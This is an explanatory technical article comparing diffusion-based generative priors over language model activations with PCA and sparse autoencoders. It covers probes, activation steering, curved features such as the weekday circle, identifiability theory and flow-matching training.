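# Generative models as learned priors over neural network activations, compared with PCA and sparse dictionaries

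## Activations and why one would model their distribution

A learned prior over activations is a statistical model of the internal states of a neural network. To build one, researchers run a trained network, such as a language model, on a very large amount of text. They record its activations, the numbers it computes partway through, and train a second network to generate new ones like them. People can then use the second network to interpret the internal states of the first, or to edit those states with less risk of breaking the first network. Luo, Feng and colleagues put the proposal in its present form in February 2026, in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, which later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They call their model a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They begin by objecting that two older tools, principal component analysis (PCA)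 and the sparse autoencoder, fix in advance what form the structure inside a network can take.

### Inside the host model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. The model uses the final version of the list to predict the next token. An activation is the list computed at one layer for one token. In Llama 1B, a small open language model from Meta with about a billion adjustable weights, each activation has 2,048 entries. In the larger Llama 8B, each has 4,096. Llama 1B has 16 layers, so a page of 500 tokens produces 8,000 activations, or about sixteen million numbers.

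Such a list is a vector, or a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of 2,048 numbers, and moving an activation along the direction means adding a multiple of that list to it, entry by entry.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the vector builds up in a particular way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it under the name residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Each layer then takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back:

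$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its feedforward part, which works on one token at a time. Layers only add to the stream, so a layer can remove something only by adding its negative. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which information passes between the parts of a transformer across layers. One vector from the middle of the network therefore holds everything that the earlier layers pass on to the later ones at that token, which makes the stream a good place to record activations.

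The vector is hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason for the 700th entry to mean anything by itself. The space is also crowded, since each feedforward layer of Llama 1B writes the outputs of 8,192 neurons into the stream's 2,048 dimensions. Looking at the neurons instead does not help much, because a single neuron tends to respond to many concepts, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*.

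The network under study is the host model. Its weights stay frozen throughout, so the second network learns about a model that does not change. The host does not have to process natural language. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) uses ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences. In that work, a residue takes the place of a token. A residue is one amino acid in the protein chain, and the term is unrelated to the residual stream. Each activation has 320 or 1,280 numbers, depending on the size of the host.

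### PCA and sparse autoencoders

PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate the method with nine measurements from each of 88 fossil teeth from early mammals. The first component is a weighted average of all nine measurements, roughly a tooth's overall size, and accounts for 78.8% of the variation. The second contrasts the three length measurements with the six for height and width, which reflects an aspect of the tooth's shape, and accounts for another 16.7%. Replacing the nine measurements with these two components therefore keeps 95.5% of the variation.

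The procedure is the same for activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to play 275 characters, averaged each model's activations for each character, and ran PCA on the averages. The leading component had characters such as bard and ghost at one end and evaluator and consultant at the other. They interpreted this component as a rough measure of how far a model is from its usual assistant persona.

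PCA cannot return more components than the vector has entries, and a language model presumably has to deal with many more than 2,048 concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by using a dictionary of directions, usually far more than the activation has dimensions. It relies on the intuition, described by Peng and colleagues, that a large dataset spans many concepts but a single sentence contains very few. The SAEs that Luo and colleagues use for comparison have 16,384 directions for Llama 1B and 131,072 for Llama 8B.

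The encoder half of an SAE takes an activation, computes an amount for each direction in the dictionary, and sets nearly all the amounts to zero. One common version keeps only the K largest. The decoder half multiplies each remaining direction by its amount and adds up the results, and training adjusts both halves until the sum is close to the original activation. The directions in the dictionary are called its features, and researchers name a feature by looking at the tokens on which its amount is large. Early SAEs, trained on a small language model, had features with names like "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers", and a later one had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If one dictionary contained both the Arabic text and Golden Gate Bridge features, a token in an Arabic article about the bridge might have a large amount of one, somewhat less of the other, small amounts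 of a few other features, and zero for the rest.

Both methods describe an activation as a sum of fixed directions, and the SAE also requires that only a few are active at once. Some structure fits this description poorly. The interpretability company Goodfire found that a Llama model's activations for the days of the week form seven clusters, in order, around a circle. PCA can show the circle with two components, and an SAE can give each day its own direction. But neither has a single component or feature that represents position on the circle, and a researcher who saw only a list of features might not notice the circle.

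### Probes and steering

Researchers want to do two things with activations, read them and change them, and each has a standard technique.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact about a text from an activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no probing tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In one task, the text is an athlete's name and the probe predicts whether that person plays basketball (yes for Jimmy Butler, no for Steve Balboni). They run the host model on each name, take the activation at the last token, fit the probe on labeled names, and score it on names it has not seen.

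The score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.9 means that the probe gives a random basketball player a higher score than a random other athlete nine times out of ten. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't require choosing a cutoff between yes and no.

A probe may take the whole activation as input, or only one number derived from it, such as the value of a single SAE feature. The one-number probe tests the features. If one number is enough to pick out the basketball players, the method that produced it has put the concept in one place, where a person can find it. A good score on either kind of probe does not show that the host model uses the information.

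Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. The usual edit adds a fixed direction. To find a direction for positive sentiment, for instance, a researcher can subtract the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive texts. The direction can also come from an SAE. Anthropic used an SAE's Golden Gate Bridge feature to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in its answers whatever the subject. Lu and colleagues added a vector at a middle layer, at every token, to move their models towards or away from the assistant persona.

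Luo and colleagues observe that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself to have the desired effect. An edit of that size can leave the activation off-distribution, meaning unlike any activation that the host produces unedited. The later layers were trained on ordinary activations, so there is no reason to expect sensible output from them on anything else. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, Llama 8B continues the words "as a young child," under a strong push towards positive sentiment. It writes "I was a very good student" and then repeats the sentence until it reaches the length limit.

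Many researchers call such an activation "off-manifold", which implies that real activations lie on or near a thin curved surface, the manifold, within the much larger space of possible vectors. "Off-distribution" implies only that activations occur often in some regions of the space and rarely or never in others.

### What a prior over activations is for

A generative model, such as an image generator, learns from examples to produce new ones like them. To do this well, it has to represent, explicitly or implicitly, a probability distribution that captures which examples are common, which are rare, and which almost never occur. In statistics, a prior is the distribution one holds before looking at a particular case. A prior over activations is such a distribution for the activations a host model tends to produce.

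Much of the value of modeling the joint distribution is that it captures which combinations of values are unusual. Among adults, a height of 195 cm is not strange, nor is a weight of 45 kg, but a person with both would be very unusual. Separate lists of normal heights and weights would miss this. Steering resembles adding 30 cm to someone's height without changing their weight. Activations with 2,048 dimensions have far too many such relations for anyone to write down by hand.

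Luo and colleagues chose a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, which learns to remove noise from corrupted examples. They had two precedents in mind. Image diffusion models can turn an unrealistic picture into a realistic one with the same content, and the numbers they compute along the way are useful features for other tasks. Each precedent suggests a use for a prior over activations, and Hinjos and Urcelay call these uses "lens" and "prior".

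The generative model can supply features for interpreting the host model. To tell signal from noise in the host's activations, it must have learned a good deal about what the signal consists of. Its hidden units, which Luo and colleagues call meta-neurons, are therefore candidates for the role that SAE features play now, and researchers can probe them the same way.

The other use is to check and repair edited activations. The prior might measure how unusual an activation has become after an edit. It might also move the edited activation back towards what is typical while keeping the change the researcher wanted. A repair that goes too far undoes the steering, because the most typical activation would be one without the edit.

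A generative model is harder to inspect than PCA. A principal component is a direction that one can write down and examine, whereas what a diffusion model learns is spread over the weights of another large neural network. A generative model also makes some assumptions. GLP, for example, models each token's activation separately, so it does not capture relations between neighbouring tokens. It does not, however, assume that structure in activations is linear or sparse.

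### What would count as evidence

A generative model that assumes neither linearity nor sparsity might find structure that PCA and sparse dictionaries miss. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for example, could miss structure in two ways. It might lack some information about the activation, or it might spread that information across a dozen features where a generative model represents it in one unit. In the second case, the generative model would be easier to interpret, but it would not reveal anything new about the host model.

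Theory can establish what each method can represent, but not whether real activations have that structure. A more direct test is to draw new activations from the trained model and compare them with real ones. A close match is a minimum requirement for a prior, but it is little evidence that the model's internal units are interpretable. To test interpretability, researchers probe single units and compare the scores with those of SAE features. They need a further test to distinguish new information from information that is only better concentrated in single units.

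Edits are harder to judge, because nobody knows how a large language model should respond to them. Researchers can instead study small networks on tasks where they know the right response, and check whether an off-distribution edit leads to a false conclusion. In full-sized language models, they steer with and without the correction and check whether the text shows the intended quality and still reads well, often using another language model to grade it. Protein models allow a stricter check, because researchers can calculate properties such as electric charge from the generated sequence and use a separate program to predict whether the protein would fold.

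Luo and colleagues also suggest that the diffusion model's training error might identify unusual activations. Researchers can test this on activations that are unusual for known reasons. For any of these uses, a simpler model of the distribution, such as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, may work as well as a diffusion model. If it does, the benefit comes from modelling the distribution in general, and the large denoising network is unnecessary.

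## Theory: what PCA, sparse dictionaries and generative models each assume

PCA returns a list of directions, and a sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary. Each method is closely related to a probability model from the 1990s. Those models describe which activations are common, so we can use them to compare the older methods with a diffusion model as priors over activations.

Suppose a host model produced only seven different activations, one for each day of the week, and each activation had only two entries. The seven activations are equally common and evenly spaced, in weekday order, around a circle of radius 1. This is a simplified version of the weekday circle that Goodfire found in a Llama model.

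### PCA as a single Gaussian

Michael Tipping and Christopher Bishop's probabilistic PCA turns PCA into a recipe for generating data:

$$a = Wz + \mu + \varepsilon$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $\mu$ the average activation. The columns of $W$ are directions, and $z$ is a short vector of independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so $Wz$ moves the activation a random distance along each direction. $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry. In the best fit to a dataset, the columns of $W$ span the same subspace as PCA's leading components.

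Sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so the recipe produces a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. Its density has one peak, at the mean, and falls off in every direction.

The average of the seven weekdays is the centre of the circle, and their variance is 0.5 in every direction. The fitted Gaussian therefore has the density

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\pi}\, e^{-r^2}$$

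where $r$ is the distance from the centre. At the centre this is about 0.32, and at each weekday it is about 0.12. The prior is $e$ times denser (about 2.7 times) at a point where the host never puts an activation than at the points where it always does. If one drew new activations from this prior, about 22% of them would land within half a radius of the centre. No other Gaussian would fit better. As a way to compress the data, PCA is perfect here, since two components retain everything. It fails only as a description of where activations lie.

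The failure matters for steering. If a researcher moves a Monday activation in a straight line towards Thursday, three-sevenths of a turn away, the activation is about 0.22 from the centre at the halfway point. The Gaussian is 2.6 times as dense there as at Monday or Thursday, so a check based on it would score the half-finished edit as more typical than a real weekday.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

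Bruno Olshausen and David Field's sparse coding starts from a similar recipe:

$$a = Ds + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions in the dictionary, and $s$ lists the amount of each. As in probabilistic PCA, the amounts are independent, but here each follows a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, such as $p(s_j) \propto e^{-|s_j|/b}$. Most amounts are then close to zero and a few are large.

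Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, use this model to interpret SAE training. Given an activation, one can ask which amounts most probably produced it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $s$ given $a$ is proportional to the probability of $a$ given $s$, times the prior probability of $s$:

$$p(s \mid a) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a - Ds\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\prod_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{|s_j|}{b}\right)$$

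The most probable $s$ minimises the negative logarithm of this expression. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ and dropping constants leaves

$$\lVert a - Ds\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |s_j|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the amounts, which early SAEs used to make their features sparse. The usual SAE loss therefore corresponds to assuming Gaussian noise and a prior that most amounts are near zero.

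Sparse coding solves this minimisation separately for each activation. An SAE instead trains a single encoder layer to compute the amounts in one pass, which is much faster but may miss the best solution. The version that keeps only the K largest amounts replaces the penalty with a hard limit.

An SAE does not provide a usable probability density. Under sparse coding, the density of an activation is an average over every $s$ that could have produced it, weighted by the prior. SAE training uses only one $s$ per activation, so it never computes that average. With a hard limit, the prior over the amounts is not even proper, because any K of them can take any size, and equal weight on infinitely many sizes cannot add up to 1. A researcher can still use the reconstruction error to flag strange activations, but that error only measures how close an activation is to some sparse sum, which the host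 may never produce.

An SAE would probably reconstruct the weekday activations well. With seven directions, one for each day, it can rebuild each activation exactly by using one direction with an amount of 1. The dictionary works less well as a prior, because sparse coding treats the amounts as independent, while a token that names Monday does not also name Thursday. If each feature were active one time in seven, independently of the rest, 34% of generated activations would have no active features and would sit at the empty centre, 26% would have two or more, and only 40% would match real weekdays.

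A sparse dictionary also fails to detect the Monday-to-Thursday edit. The halfway point equals 0.12 of Tuesday plus 0.12 of Wednesday, so its reconstruction error is zero, and its sparsity penalty is about a quarter of a real weekday's.

### Flows and diffusion models

Generative neural networks learn the shape of the data rather than assuming a formula for it. A normalising flow passes Gaussian noise through an invertible network trained so that its outputs match the data. Because the network is invertible, we can compute an exact density from how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. The best way to do this depends on where the data are common, so a good denoiser implies a density, although the model does not output one directly.

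Suppose someone picks a day of the week at random, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each entry of its vector, and ends up at the point halfway between Monday and Thursday. This point is about 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and further from the other three days. By Bayes' rule, there is an 82% chance that the original was Tuesday or Wednesday. An ideal denoiser moves the point towards an average of the seven days, weighted by their probabilities. If it repeats this at lower and lower noise, the point ends up at a single day.

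Generated activations would therefore gather at the seven weekdays, with almost none near the centre. The same network could have learned a continuous ring or a spiral if the data had that shape. Correcting the half-finished edit would also restore a plausible activation, but usually one for Tuesday or Wednesday rather than what the researcher wanted, because a prior over activations contains no information about the researcher's goal.

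### Curved features in real models

The comparison matters because real activations have structure that neither a Gaussian cloud nor a sparse sum captures. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They counted a feature only if no rotation could split it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. To find candidates, they grouped similar SAE directions and examined what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found circular features representing the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century.

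They also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation for Monday to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. Finding a circle is only weak evidence that a model uses it, since GPT-2 has the weekday circle but solves only 8 of the 49 problems.

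The straight-line problem also appears in practice. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations between weekdays in small steps. Along a straight line, the output probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. Along a curve fitted through the seven days, the probability moved through the days in order.

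A second well-studied case is how models know when to break a line in fixed-width text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters since the last line break. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions were needed to hold 95% of the curve's variance, even though a linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). Replacing the position on the curve changed where the model broke lines. They argue that such a curve is a compromise, because 150 separate directions would waste space and a straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

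Fitted shapes can fail outside the range of data they were based on. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealised helix fits a base model's character counts fairly well between 20 and 150 ($R^2$ of 0.69), but $R^2$ drops to 0.18 when the range extends to 300.

Even the weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured how strongly small changes at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B affect a late one. The effect was smallest near the seven weekdays and larger between them, as one would expect if the model had seven separate states and did not use the points in between. There was also little sign that those points encode time of day, which would place Sunday night close to Monday. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and moving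 the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the model's predicted hour.

When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre and stayed close to one of the two days' directions. This is much like what a sparse dictionary assumes, where a direction is present in varying amounts. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate where real activations lie.

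They also looked at ordinary web text, where the circle is much harder to see. Activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 of the radius apart. Much of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. When they swapped the other six days into each passage and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23. So the centre is empty only for a given context, whereas in the small example it is simply empty. A model of the whole activation could in principle still learn this, because other parts of the activation carry information about the context.

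### What dictionaries do with curves

An SAE can reconstruct a curve, but it tends to divide the curve among several features. For example, a dictionary could cover the weekday plane with four directions (up, down, left and right). A point on the diagonal would then need two amounts of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. If the point had its own direction, the penalty would be 1. The penalty is therefore lower with many directions around the circle than with a few that span the plane. Lubana and colleagues prove a related result for SAEs that limit the number of active features. If the limit is no larger than the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally, an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some activations that are very close together. They see this as one cause of feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides what a person would call one concept among several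 narrower features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs of five designs on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained at least 85% of the variance. The SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant features, whereas ideally a small fixed group would span it. For the years, some features responded to the decade, and others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years. The curve was still present in the combined output, but it was not visible in any single feature.

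Dictionary features worked better for Gurnee and colleagues, who first noticed the character count through ten features, each active over a range of counts. Together, the ten features closely reconstructed the curve. The researchers regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features were easier to discover, and the curve made some of the computation easier to follow. The researchers call the dictionary's many small pieces a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

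*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that different SAE designs also suit different arrangements of concepts. In a standard SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest feature activations, compares features with one another, so it can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But it gives every concept the same number of features, whether the concept varies in two dimensions or a hundred.

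They tested this on artificial two-dimensional clusters, using F1 to measure how exactly a feature picks out a cluster, with 1 as a perfect score. The standard SAEs' best features scored 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could. A new design based on distances to learned reference points scored 1 on both, though it assumes that distance separates concepts.

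### The case for linear features

None of this shows that most features are curved. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of SAE directions in GPT-2 and found only a few circles they could interpret. They do not know whether few exist or their method missed them. Bhalla and colleagues found curves for age, temperature and colour as well as weekdays, but they chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote prompts in which little else changed, so their results don't show how common curves are. Researchers have also found single directions for many things, including the truth of a statement and the latitude of a place. Even the weekday circle lies in a plane, which a few dictionary directions can span.

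The reconstruction error of SAEs is further evidence. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in SAEs for two Gemma models and a Llama model. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, which it could not do if the error were random noise, as sparse coding assumes. A linear function also predicted 15% to 72% of the error itself, depending on the SAE.

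They suggest that the predictable part of the error consists largely of ordinary linear features that the dictionary has not learned yet, which favours the linear view. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features was fixed. SAEs trained on it also produced less interpretable features. It might contain curved features, but some of it could also come from the encoder choosing imperfect amounts of each feature. This remainder is a reason to try a more flexible model, but its persistence doesn't show what shape it has.

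### Assumptions that remain in a generative model

Luo and colleagues write that GLP "imposes no structural assumptions". That is too strong as a general claim, but a diffusion model does not require one peak or a sparse sum, which matters most for the weekdays.

The network's structure also imposes assumptions, because a network of limited size, trained on a limited number of activations, learns some distributions more easily than others. GLP, for example, is a stack of feedforward layers, and Luo and colleagues found in early experiments that it generated poor activations unless these layers were wide enough relative to the activation's dimension. Nobody can write down which distributions a given network will learn well, so these assumptions are harder to state than PCA's, which fit in one line.

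The noise and the training loss also bias the generative model towards features with high variance. Luo and colleagues rescale each entry of the activation to the same variance and then add equal Gaussian noise to all of them, but directions that combine many entries can still differ greatly in variance. If the weekday circle had a radius of 0.1 on this scale, noise of 0.3 would hide which day it was, and the network could learn about the circle only from lightly corrupted examples. Features with little variance also contribute little to the squared-error loss, even though the host may depend heavily on them. PCA and SAEs share this bias.

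GLP and most SAEs also assume that each token can be modelled separately. Lubana and colleagues found that, in the language models they studied, the activations of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions in which activations vary also grew as the text went on. A prior over single activations averages over these effects of context and position. It would probably not flag an edit that turned Monday into a normal Thursday, even in a sentence plainly about Monday.

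### Why a density does not fix its own coordinates

A perfect prior would still leave open which features to read from it. The simplest case is the Gaussian. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, point out the problem for factor analysis, a close relative of probabilistic PCA that allows a different noise level in each entry. If $Q$ is any rotation, then

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

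The directions in $WQ$ differ from those in $W$, but they give the same covariance and therefore the same Gaussian. The data determine the subspace but not the axes within it. PCA chooses the axes by convention, taking the direction of greatest variance first. For the weekdays, this convention cannot select the axes, because the variance is 0.5 in every direction.

Natural coordinates cannot always be recovered from a distribution, even a complicated one. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from recordings of a crowded room. This is possible when the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, but Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that it fails in general when the mixing is nonlinear. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) summarises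 the result as infinitely many solutions with "no trivial relation with each other".

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a generative model's hidden variables cannot be identified from the data alone. If independent hidden variables, such as an object's shape and colour, generate the data, then infinitely many other sets of independent hidden variables generate exactly the same data. In each of these sets, every variable depends on all the original ones.

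One can construct an example in three steps:

1. Stretch and squeeze each original variable separately until it has a standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Rotate the resulting variables together, for instance by replacing two of them, $z_1$ and $z_2$, with $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These are again independent standard Gaussians.
3. Undo the stretching from the first step.

The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but changing the object's colour now changes all of them. Both versions produce identical data, so no amount of data can show which is right. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods designed to separate such variables. The random starting point and training settings mattered more than the method, and without labels there seemed to be no way to tell which models had succeeded.

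Extra information or assumptions can remove the ambiguity. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves that the sources can be recovered, up to a separate rescaling of each one, if another observed variable changes their distributions strongly enough and in varied enough ways. This variable could be a class label, a time segment or an experimental condition, according to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026). *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions, including a form of sparsity, under which no such variable is needed. GLP receives no labels or neighbouring tokens and does not impose sparsity, so none of these results applies to it.

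Sparse dictionaries still have this problem to some extent. Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curves are part of the reason, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into segments. Still, the preference for sparse sums gives an SAE some basis for choosing one set of directions over another. A diffusion model does not assume sparse sums, so it can represent a wider range of shapes, but there is one less reason to expect its internal units to correspond to concepts.

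The theorems concern independent hidden variables that generate the data, and meta-neurons are not variables of that kind. The difficulty is, if anything, greater for meta-neurons, because the training loss depends only on the denoiser's output, so two diffusion models could generate the same activations with quite different hidden units. If meta-neurons do correspond to human concepts, the cause must be the architecture and the training process. A low loss cannot establish that they do, so researchers have to test the units themselves.

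## How a diffusion model of activations is built and trained

Luo and colleagues train GLP only to remove noise from activations. They use flow matching, a form of diffusion in which the network learns the direction and speed at which a noisy activation should move to become a clean one.

### Training on noisy activations

The first step is to standardise the activations by subtracting each entry's average over the data and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every entry has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise also has a variance of 1 in every entry, and without this step it would be much larger than the activations. An average Llama 8B activation has a length of 11.6, while a vector of 4,096 standard Gaussian draws has a length of about 64.

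Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a standardised activation $z_0$. Draw a vector of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and a random number $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the activation with the noise: $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$.
3. Give the network $z_t$ and $t$, and have it predict $\epsilon - z_0$.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error of the prediction.

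The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\,\lVert u_\theta(z_t, t) - (\epsilon - z_0)\rVert^2$$

where $u_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over activations, noise and values of $t$.

The target $\epsilon - z_0$ is a velocity, the rate at which $z_t$ changes with $t$. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, $z_t$ moves in a straight line from the activation to the noise. Moving in the opposite direction leads back to the activation.

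The network cannot predict this velocity exactly, because many combinations of activation and noise produce the same $z_t$. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average velocity over all of them, weighted by their probability. Since $\epsilon - z_0$ equals $(z_t - z_0)/t$, the average velocity also gives the average clean activation:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z_t] = z_t - t\,u(z_t, t)$$

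A network can get this average right only if it has learned which activations are common.

### An example with one number

Suppose each activation is a single number, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network receives $z_t = 0.4$ at $t = 0.5$. If the original was +1, the noise was −0.2, because half of 1 plus half of −0.2 is 0.4. If the original was −1, the noise was 1.8. A standard Gaussian is about five times as dense at −0.2 as at 1.8, so the probability that the original was +1 is 0.83.

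The velocity is −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 for an original of +1, and 1.8 + 1 = 2.8 for an original of −1. The ideal prediction is the weighted average:

$$0.832 \times (-1.2) + 0.168 \times 2.8 \approx -0.53$$

To remove noise, the sampler moves from $t$ to a smaller value $t'$ by the rule

$$z_{t'} = z_t + u_\theta(z_t, t)\,(t' - t)$$

A single step from $t = 0.5$ to $t' = 0$ gives 0.4 + (−0.53)(−0.5) = 0.66. This is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by their chances, and the host never produces it. Five steps of 0.1 do much better:

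| $t$ | $z_t$ | Chance that the original was +1 | Ideal velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.83 | −0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.97 | −1.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.9999 | −1.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | nearly 1 | −1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | nearly 1 | −1.42 |
| 0 | 1.00 | | |

The first step moves the number only slightly towards the average. The network then makes a new prediction at a lower noise level, where the original value is less ambiguous. By $t = 0.3$, an original value of −1 would have required a noise value of 4.2, which a Gaussian almost never produces. The average clean activation is therefore practically +1, and the remaining steps move the number straight towards it.

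GLP uses the standard method, which has to take many small steps. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a way to avoid this. Its network learns the average velocity over an interval of time, so one step can cover the interval.

To generate an activation from scratch, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t = 1$. There, $z_t$ contains no information about any activation, so a single step would always produce the average of all activations. That average is 0 in this example and the empty centre of the circle for the weekdays in the previous section. With enough small steps, every positive starting number ends near +1 and every negative one near −1. Half of all Gaussian draws are positive, so the two values come out equally often, as they should. Luo and colleagues take 20 steps to correct an edited activation and 1,000 when they measure the quality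 of generated ones.

### What a given loss means

Even a perfect network cannot reach zero loss. In the example, the ideal prediction at $z_t = 0.4$ is −0.53, but the true velocity is either −1.2 or 2.8, so the expected squared error at that point is 2.2. Interpreting a loss value therefore requires a baseline.

A network that always predicted zero would have a loss of 2 per entry, 1 from the variance of the noise and 1 from the variance of the standardised activation. Hinjos and Urcelay use this as a trivial baseline. Their best model for the smaller protein host reached a loss of 0.835.

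A single Gaussian, the prior that corresponds to PCA, is a more demanding baseline. If the activations have variance $\lambda_i$ along principal component $i$, the ideal denoiser for a Gaussian has an expected squared error of $\lambda_i / ((1-t)^2\lambda_i + t^2)$ along that component. Averaged over $t$ and over the $d$ components, its loss is

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\lambda_i}$$

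After standardising, the component variances average 1. If they were all equal, the loss would be 1.57. If a tenth of the components held 90% of the variance, the loss would be 0.94, even with no structure in the data beyond correlations between entries. Real activations tend to have uneven variances, so much of the drop from 2 to 0.835 could come from information that PCA also captures. It is more useful to compare 0.835 with the loss this formula gives for the same activations.

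### The network

GLP's denoiser is a stack of feedforward blocks that follow the design of those in Llama 3. It has no attention layers, because it handles one token at a time and has no other tokens to attend to. In outline, each block computes

$$x \leftarrow x + W_3\big[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(s(t)\odot W_1x)\odot W_2x\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the block's input, the $W$'s are learned matrices, $s(t)$ is a learned set of multipliers that depends on the noise level, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for very negative inputs and returns large positive inputs almost unchanged. The factor containing SiLU thus acts as a gate on $W_2x$. Machine-learning researchers call this type of layer SwiGLU. As in the host, each block adds its result to a running vector.

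The multipliers $s(t)$ are the only part specific to diffusion. They are necessary because the right prediction depends heavily on the noise level. In the one-number example, an input of 0.4 at $t = 0.1$ almost certainly came from +1, and the ideal velocity is −6. At $t = 0.9$ the same input is nearly all noise, so the chance that it came from +1 is only 52%, and the ideal velocity is about +0.39.

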